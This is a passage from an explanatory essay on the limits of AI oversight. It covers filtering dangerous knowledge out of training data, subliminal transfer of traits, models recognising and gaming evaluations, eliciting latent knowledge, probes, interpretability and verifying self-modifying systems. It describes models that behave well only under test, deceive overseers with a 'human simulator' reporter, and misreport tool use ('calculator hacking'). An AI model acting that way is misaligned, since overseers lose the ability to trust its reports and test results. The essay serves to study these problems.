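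They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, whereas earlier safeguards added after training typically fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't give the models the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a safeguard that had only suppressed the knowledge in a finished model. This suggests the filtered models had never learned the material, unlike the models in the last section, whose supposedly deleted facts returned after retraining on other facts.

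Still, 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cheaply train for longer, and expect the main obstacle to be collecting good data. The public dataset and test they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering no longer protected the models when the researchers put a passage containing the answer before each question; the filtered models then did well. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal activity on the topic, prevented this, but no combination they tested withstood both further training and a passage in the prompt. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that filtered models may also regain a capability through online search. A company that runs its own model can restore the capability for trusted users by giving only them access to a database of the withheld material.

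In later work, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for something dangerous, while preserving the rest of biology. They point out that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Removing whole documents would either miss such fragments or discard a lot of harmless text.

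Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was about 30. Both effects were larger in larger models, which is encouraging for filtering, since one might expect larger models to fill in gaps more easily. The filtered models still improved on medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones.

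A filtered model may also be able to tell what is missing. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on their models' internal activity and found that models without medical training could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well as the unfiltered model could. The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions. The researchers think the models were separating words that appeared in their training data from words that didn't. A capable model might similarly detect that its knowledge of biology stops abruptly at a certain topic, and infer what its developers were worried about.

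Besides filtering out a topic, developers can train a model to be worse at it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at medical text. To predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much further training as one trained only on filtered text.

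Filtering training data doesn't always remove much knowledge from a model. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes small models trained with and without the text that supported particular facts, such as links between named people and places. Of the 601 facts supported by one collection of text, the full model knew only 52 that the filtered model didn't. For Wikipedia, the figure was 261 of 3,221. The filtered models didn't necessarily infer the rest, because the full models hadn't learned many of the supported facts either, and the test was multiple choice, so a model could sometimes guess a person's birthplace from their name.

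Tendencies are harder to filter out than facts. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from training data has not reliably made models resistant to producing it. They suspect this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without any such knowledge. If they are right, a model can recover a tendency even more easily than a fact implied by the remaining text, because ordinary text contains nearly everything needed to reproduce the tendency.

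All these experiments measured how much small models remembered or could relearn. None of them tested whether a far more capable model, with the rest of biology in its training data and weeks to think, could derive the missing material. A large factor such as 7,000 measures the effort required, and as with RSA, that effort may fall.

### Models that have read only old text

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing that ability by training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Such a model would have much more data than the three frames in the falling-apple dispute.

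Early attempts have mostly failed. Zhang Jiaxin's Chinese newspaper report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026) describes a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and about Einstein's thought experiment with a falling lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons, but it couldn't develop this further. Usually it just imitated the style of old physics books.

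Talkie, one of the largest models of this kind, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Its developers measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

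They also tested whether such models could learn Python, a 1990s programming language, from a few examples in the prompt. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Larger models did slightly better.

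Keeping later knowledge out was difficult even for people trying hard. Old books may have modern introductions or wrong catalogue dates, and the best modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. Talkie can produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also used Claude models to train it in conversation, which was another source of modern influence.

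If a model with a 1930 cutoff describes something from 1936, it may have predicted it, or later text may have leaked into its training data, and the description alone may not show which. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to look for leaks, and treats a correct answer about an event after the cutoff as a sign of one. It also notes that a model may have seen an event but be unable to recall it, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the data were free of leaks. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1913 can't replace filtering the data, because it does not reliably remove later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports.

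Some researchers think the failures show a basic limit. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that general relativity could not have come from finding patterns in data, because too little data existed in Einstein's day. On this view, language models can find patterns and prove theorems but can't come up with new axioms. An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, which Zhang also describes, gives this view some support. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system.

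But these models were weak by current standards. Talkie's developers were still working towards a model at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Zhang also reports that in May an AI disproved a roughly 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance, though it drew on ideas already in the literature. The planetary experiment shows that a model can fail to extract a law that its data determine, but not that a better model would fail too. A developer who relies on the failure therefore has only a computational guarantee.

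### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Sometimes the data imply something no human reader could find in them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, they trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards.

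Harmful tendencies can pass through in the same way. When the lists came from a model that had become malicious through training on insecure code, the copy gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect generally requires the two models to start from the same weights, or very similar ones. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that training has changed the first model's weights by a small amount d. For any input, its outputs then change by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. A copy with the original weights, trained to match the new outputs, moves its own weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and d is

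d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which is never negative. Each small step therefore moves the copy at least partly towards the first model's weights, unless d has no effect on the outputs for that input. The input can be anything, including a request for numbers. If the second model starts from different weights, its table J is different and the argument fails.

This calculation covers one small step in which the copy matches the outputs directly, whereas the owl experiment used many steps and only the numbers that the first model happened to produce. It still explains how a list of numbers can contain information about owls. The copy can pick up that information because it shares weights with the first model, but a filter that checks the meaning of the text doesn't use those weights. Developers who train a model on another model's text can reduce this risk by choosing two models with different origins,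 but the text can still imply things in more ordinary ways.

### Substitutes for a missing concept

Even if a model never forms a certain concept, something else in it may serve the same function. In *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem*, TsviBT calls this a conceptual Doppelgänger, a concept that shares some of another's functions but that the mind keeps separate from it. Before astronomers realised that the morning star and the evening star were both Venus, their concepts of the two were Doppelgängers of each other.

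In another of the essay's examples, someone with a brain injury says they can't see anything, yet reaches straight for the handle of a coffee cup. The idea of the cup that they use in speech doesn't include its location, but whatever guides their hand does. Similarly, a mind could plan how to move an object with a certain shape and density without using its concept of a coffee cup.

TsviBT expects that punishing a mind for thinking about something, or removing the part that does, would by default encourage substitutes for the concept, because the mind still needs to understand a world that contains the thing. Searching for parts of the mind that share a lot of information with the forbidden concept might expose an obvious copy, but a substitute can also be incomplete, spread across many skills, stored outside the mind, or rebuilt only when needed.

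The essay uses thought experiments, not measurements, so it doesn't show how common such substitutes are in language models. But it suggests a weakness in filters based on words or topics. A model trained without any mention of temperature would fail every question about it, but might still learn to track the height of the mercury in a glass tube and use that to predict when water will boil.

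## Can testing or inspecting a model establish that it is aligned?

A developer can test a model's behaviour or examine its internals to judge whether it is aligned, meaning that it will act as people intend even in new situations. Here the developer is the observer, and the hidden quantity is what the model would do in situations nobody has tested.

### Models that pass the same tests

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as an identifiability problem. Each hypothesis about the model specifies how the model would act in every possible interaction. The model may also receive an evaluation signal, which is anything that correlates with being tested, such as exam-style wording. Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under a set of tests if they give the same distribution of results.

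The theorem assumes that testers see only a finite set of interactions, that a model's actions may depend on the signal, and that the hypotheses include two that agree in every tested interaction but differ elsewhere. For example, one model might always refuse to leak customers' data, while another refuses only when the conversation looks like a test. Both give every test transcript the same probability, so no analysis of the results can distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model whose compliance depended on cues that it was in a test, which shows that such models can exist.

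The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the richness assumption. If two hypotheses agree in every tested interaction, the tests can't distinguish them, whether or not the model receives a signal. To that extent the theorem restates the truism that finite tests can't cover all inputs, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result rather than a universal impossibility. The theorem also doesn't show that the bad hypothesis is likely. A calculator that has added a million pairs of numbers correctly might fail on the next pair, but few people would expect it to.

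Testers can't try every input, but they can try a random sample, which will probably reveal any common failure. This reasoning breaks down if the model reacts to signs of a test, because the tested cases then no longer represent real use, however many there are. Santos-Grueiro notes that a model may behave well in tests strategically, or may simply depend on features that the tests happen to share, and the results look the same in either case.

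### What random sampling can guarantee

Suppose each test is an independent random draw from real use, and the model fails in a fraction p of uses. The chance that n tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, the chance for 3,000 tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule that catching a failure with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/p tests.

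| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound holds even for a very intelligent model with hidden aims, if the tests are drawn at random from actual use and the testers recognise every failure. Whether the bound is good enough depends on the kind of failure. Ten thousand bad restaurant recommendations may be tolerable, but not ten thousand attempts to sabotage a company's computers.

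A model's failures may not be independent of each other, and more testing can miss this. For example, a model that misbehaves only after a certain date will pass any number of tests before that date, and all its failures will come after it.

The tests may also come from the wrong distribution. In one of Srivastava's examples, a company tests a self-driving car where snow is rare, and a customer then uses it in a snowy region. If one test trip in 100,000 has snow, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 trips include none. Suppose half the customer's trips are snowy, and the car either always or never fails in snow, with even odds. Srivastava's lower bound implies that any estimate of the customer's failure rate based on these tests will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average. Engineers who think of snow can test for it directly, but they can't do the same for conditions nobody has thought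 of.

### How far behaviour can differ between tests and use

The two-world bound from the first section also limits how well a model can tell whether it is in a test. Here TV is the total variation distance between everything the model could observe in a test and everything it could observe in real use. By the data-processing inequality, the probability of any action can't differ between the two settings by more than TV, which gives testers a useful formula:

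failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + TV

If the failure rate in tests is below 0.1% and the total variation distance between what the model observes in tests and in use is 0.01, the failure rate in use is below 1.1%, however capable the model is. Santos-Grueiro derives a similar limit from mutual information. If the model's observations carry 0.007 bits of information about whether it is in a test, the probability of any action can differ between tests and use by up to about 10 percentage points.

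If tests and real use look identical, the model's general level of suspicion doesn't matter. A model that assumes everything is real will misbehave in the tests too, where people can catch it.

Many failures are possible even when the total variation distance (TV) between test and real conversations is tiny. Suppose one real conversation in 10,000 contains something that never appears in a test, and the rest look the same as tests. TV is then only 0.0001, but ten million real conversations would include about 1,000 that the model could recognise as real.

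In practice, nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between the inputs a real model receives in testing and in deployment. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) uses information theory to describe how tests reveal that they are tests, but does not claim that anyone can measure or eliminate this leakage. Asking a model to spot tests gives only a lower bound on TV. If the model succeeds, the two distributions must differ, but if it fails, a better model might still succeed.

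### How well models recognise tests

Current models recognise many tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). They measured success by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each major company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The study builds on one by Needham and colleagues (2025), which found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

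These scores also imply a minimum total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of transcript. AUROC can't exceed 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, so a score of 0.89 means the TV is at least 0.53. With a TV that large, the formula for the failure rate in use guarantees very little.

The exact scores depend on the method. All the models Li and colleagues compared tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more realistic, and a set of questions that suits one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08. Nobody has ruled out that a model may also hide its ability. These problems cast little doubt on the finding that models do far better than chance.

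Models can recognise a test when asked, and they also think about being tested unprompted. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training run in which signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

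One remedy is to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the last reply and had a new model write another. They then compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real conversations, in these simulated ones and in traditional tests for scheming, which check whether a model secretly works against its developers.

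| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Simulated use | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classified the conversation as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| The model reasoned about how others would oversee or judge it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

This is a big improvement on traditional tests, nearly all of which GPT-5.2 recognised as tests. But it shows only that GPT-5.2 found few differences between real and simulated conversations, and a more capable model might find more. Simulation is harder when the model uses tools, because another model has to invent the tools' responses. At first, a judge based on GPT-5.4 picked out the real run 88% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator more information, such as the relevant code and past tool responses, the judge did no better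 than chance.

The simulations also correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour rose or fell in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed by at least half between models. OpenAI's existing tests, based on difficult prompts, did so in 7.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system. Small technical differences can therefore greatly change a model's behaviour, even when it shows no sign of suspecting a test.

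OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a failure would still occur about 50 times in ten million messages. The paper therefore recommends continuing to search deliberately for severe failures.

### Asking the model what it knows

A model may contain information that its overseers can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. But a plan might look good only because someone swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. The predictor has to account for this to forecast the video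 correctly, so the information is somewhere inside it.

The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's information into human terms. Another, the human simulator, gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Both answer yes when the diamond is plainly safe and no when a thief plainly takes it. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

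The two reporters have the same training loss, so which one training produces depends on the training method. The same was true of the language models discussed earlier, which had equal losses but behaved differently. Mistakes by the human labellers would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

Attempts to favour the direct translator have run into counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn the reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that fit the video. Its answers would vary but give no information about what really happened to the diamond.

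In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. An agent that simulates the evaluation can earn the same rewards in training as an honest one. The theorem doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, and it doesn't cover training that favours honest agents for some other reason, such as evidence from their internals.

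Researchers can also check whether a model's statements match its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses the fact that a model's choices should add no information about the truth beyond its stated probabilities if those are its real beliefs. If a model puts the chance of rain at 30% every day but packs an umbrella mostly on days when it later rains, its actions reveal knowledge that its stated probabilities leave out.

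*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many responses, then tested how well a single stated probability could replace them. For the best models, the stated probability kept over 90% of the predictive performance. This suggests capable models now give a fairly good summary of the beliefs they act on. The result is weaker evidence against the human simulator, which could also answer many questions consistently.

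### Searching for beliefs inside the network

Another approach is to read beliefs from a network's internal activity with a probe, a small classifier trained on that activity. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a way to train the probe without labels showing which answers are true. The method relies on the idea that truth has consistency properties that few other features share. For example, if "yes" is the true answer to a question, "no" is false.

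The method shows the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy these conditions perfectly. For example, h could be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero, although h has nothing to do with truth.

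The proof doesn't show that a simple probe could express this feature, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on a language model given film reviews. When they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, many of the probes learned to detect the word instead of whether the review was positive. When they added a character's opinion of each review, the probes predicted the opinion. The researchers caution that these probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

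A better method might test for more properties of knowledge than consistency between yes and no answers. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a model trained on internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many people and groups, and those beliefs would also be roughly consistent. Others have replied that a model may have only a few features with these properties, so people could examine each one.

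Training a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false avoids the problem with random words. But the labels cover only what people know, and the probe may learn something other than truth that also fits them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. But it found that the internal pattern marking what people of a past era believed was almost entirely separate from the pattern for truth. This is some evidence that models distinguish what people think from what is true, which a direct translator would need them to do.

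### One network with thousands of explanations

Developers have all of a model's weights, so they can find out how it responds to any input by running it. They have enough information to determine its response to every possible input, but not enough computing power to run them all. Similarly, a public key determines its private key, but deriving the private key takes too much computation. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the algorithm a network uses, could help because one explanation might cover many inputs.

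Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual standards lead to a single explanation. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and outputs 1 if either is true.

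The researchers found 85 parts of the network, called circuits, that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid interpretations as logical steps, or more than 45,000 in total. The researchers also worked in reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that behaved like their steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

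In toy networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Large language models, which learn many tasks, may therefore have fewer possible interpretations than these toy networks, but there is no proof that they do. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

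One reply is that an explanation only has to predict and control the network's behaviour. For safety this is partly right, because an overseer can accept thousands of explanations if they all give the same answer to the question that matters. In the first section, for example, the total of $10 ruled out six oranges without determining what the person bought. But explanations that agree on the inputs people have studied may disagree on others.

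A second reply is to set a stricter standard for explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should have to account for the whole network, including the parts it would otherwise leave out, or pass several different kinds of check. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities, which would favour simpler explanations. But simplicity did not single out one explanation in the XOR experiments.

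### Checking a system that changes itself

A system that can modify itself needs checking more than once. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to its own parameters. Over an endless series of proposals, the gate's chances of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total so that the system can stay safe forever, while the gate's chances of accepting a safe change must add up to infinity so that the system keeps improving.

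Scrivens proves that a classifier can't meet both conditions if safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features it examines and the permitted risk falls fast enough. At each step,

chance of accepting a safe change ≤ C × (chance of accepting an unsafe change)^β,

where C and β depend on the overlap and β is less than 1. Suppose C is 2, β is ½, and the permitted risk at step n is 1/n⁴. The chance of accepting a safe change is then at most 2/n², and these chances add up to only about 3.3 over all future steps.

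The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It assumes continuous parameters and, in its main form, distributions that stay fixed as the system changes. Scrivens also acknowledges that a classifier may meet both conditions if the risk falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n × (ln n)²), which still keeps the total risk finite.

Another theorem covers a limited number of steps. For a million proposals and a total risk of 1, Scrivens calculates that a classifier would accept at most 87 safe changes, compared with about 500,000 for a "verifier". The figure of 87 holds if the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose means are one standard deviation apart. If the means were five standard deviations apart, the same formula would give a limit of about 597,000, which is more than the verifier accepts.

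The verifier starts from a model already known to be safe, with some margin m before it becomes unsafe. If behaviour changes by at most L for each unit of change in the parameters, every model within a distance of m/L is also safe, and the verifier accepts all of them. But the verifier, like a classifier, is a rule for accepting or rejecting changes. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses the distance from the safe model, and no unsafe model is within m/L. A classifier that used the same feature could do just as well. The theorem's limit therefore comes from relying on features that don't separate safe changes from unsafe ones, not from a basic difference between classifying and verifying.

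Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2 and counted a change as safe if it kept perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below twice its starting level. All 50 changes tested within the permitted distance were safe. But Scrivens estimated L from samples and added a safety factor, so the guarantee depends on that estimate. On their own, the 50 safe results show only that the failure rate is probably below about 6%.

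Predicting text well is also different from being aligned, because a model with harmful goals could do it. To use this method for alignment, developers would need a precise definition of aligned behaviour and a starting model they already knew was aligned.
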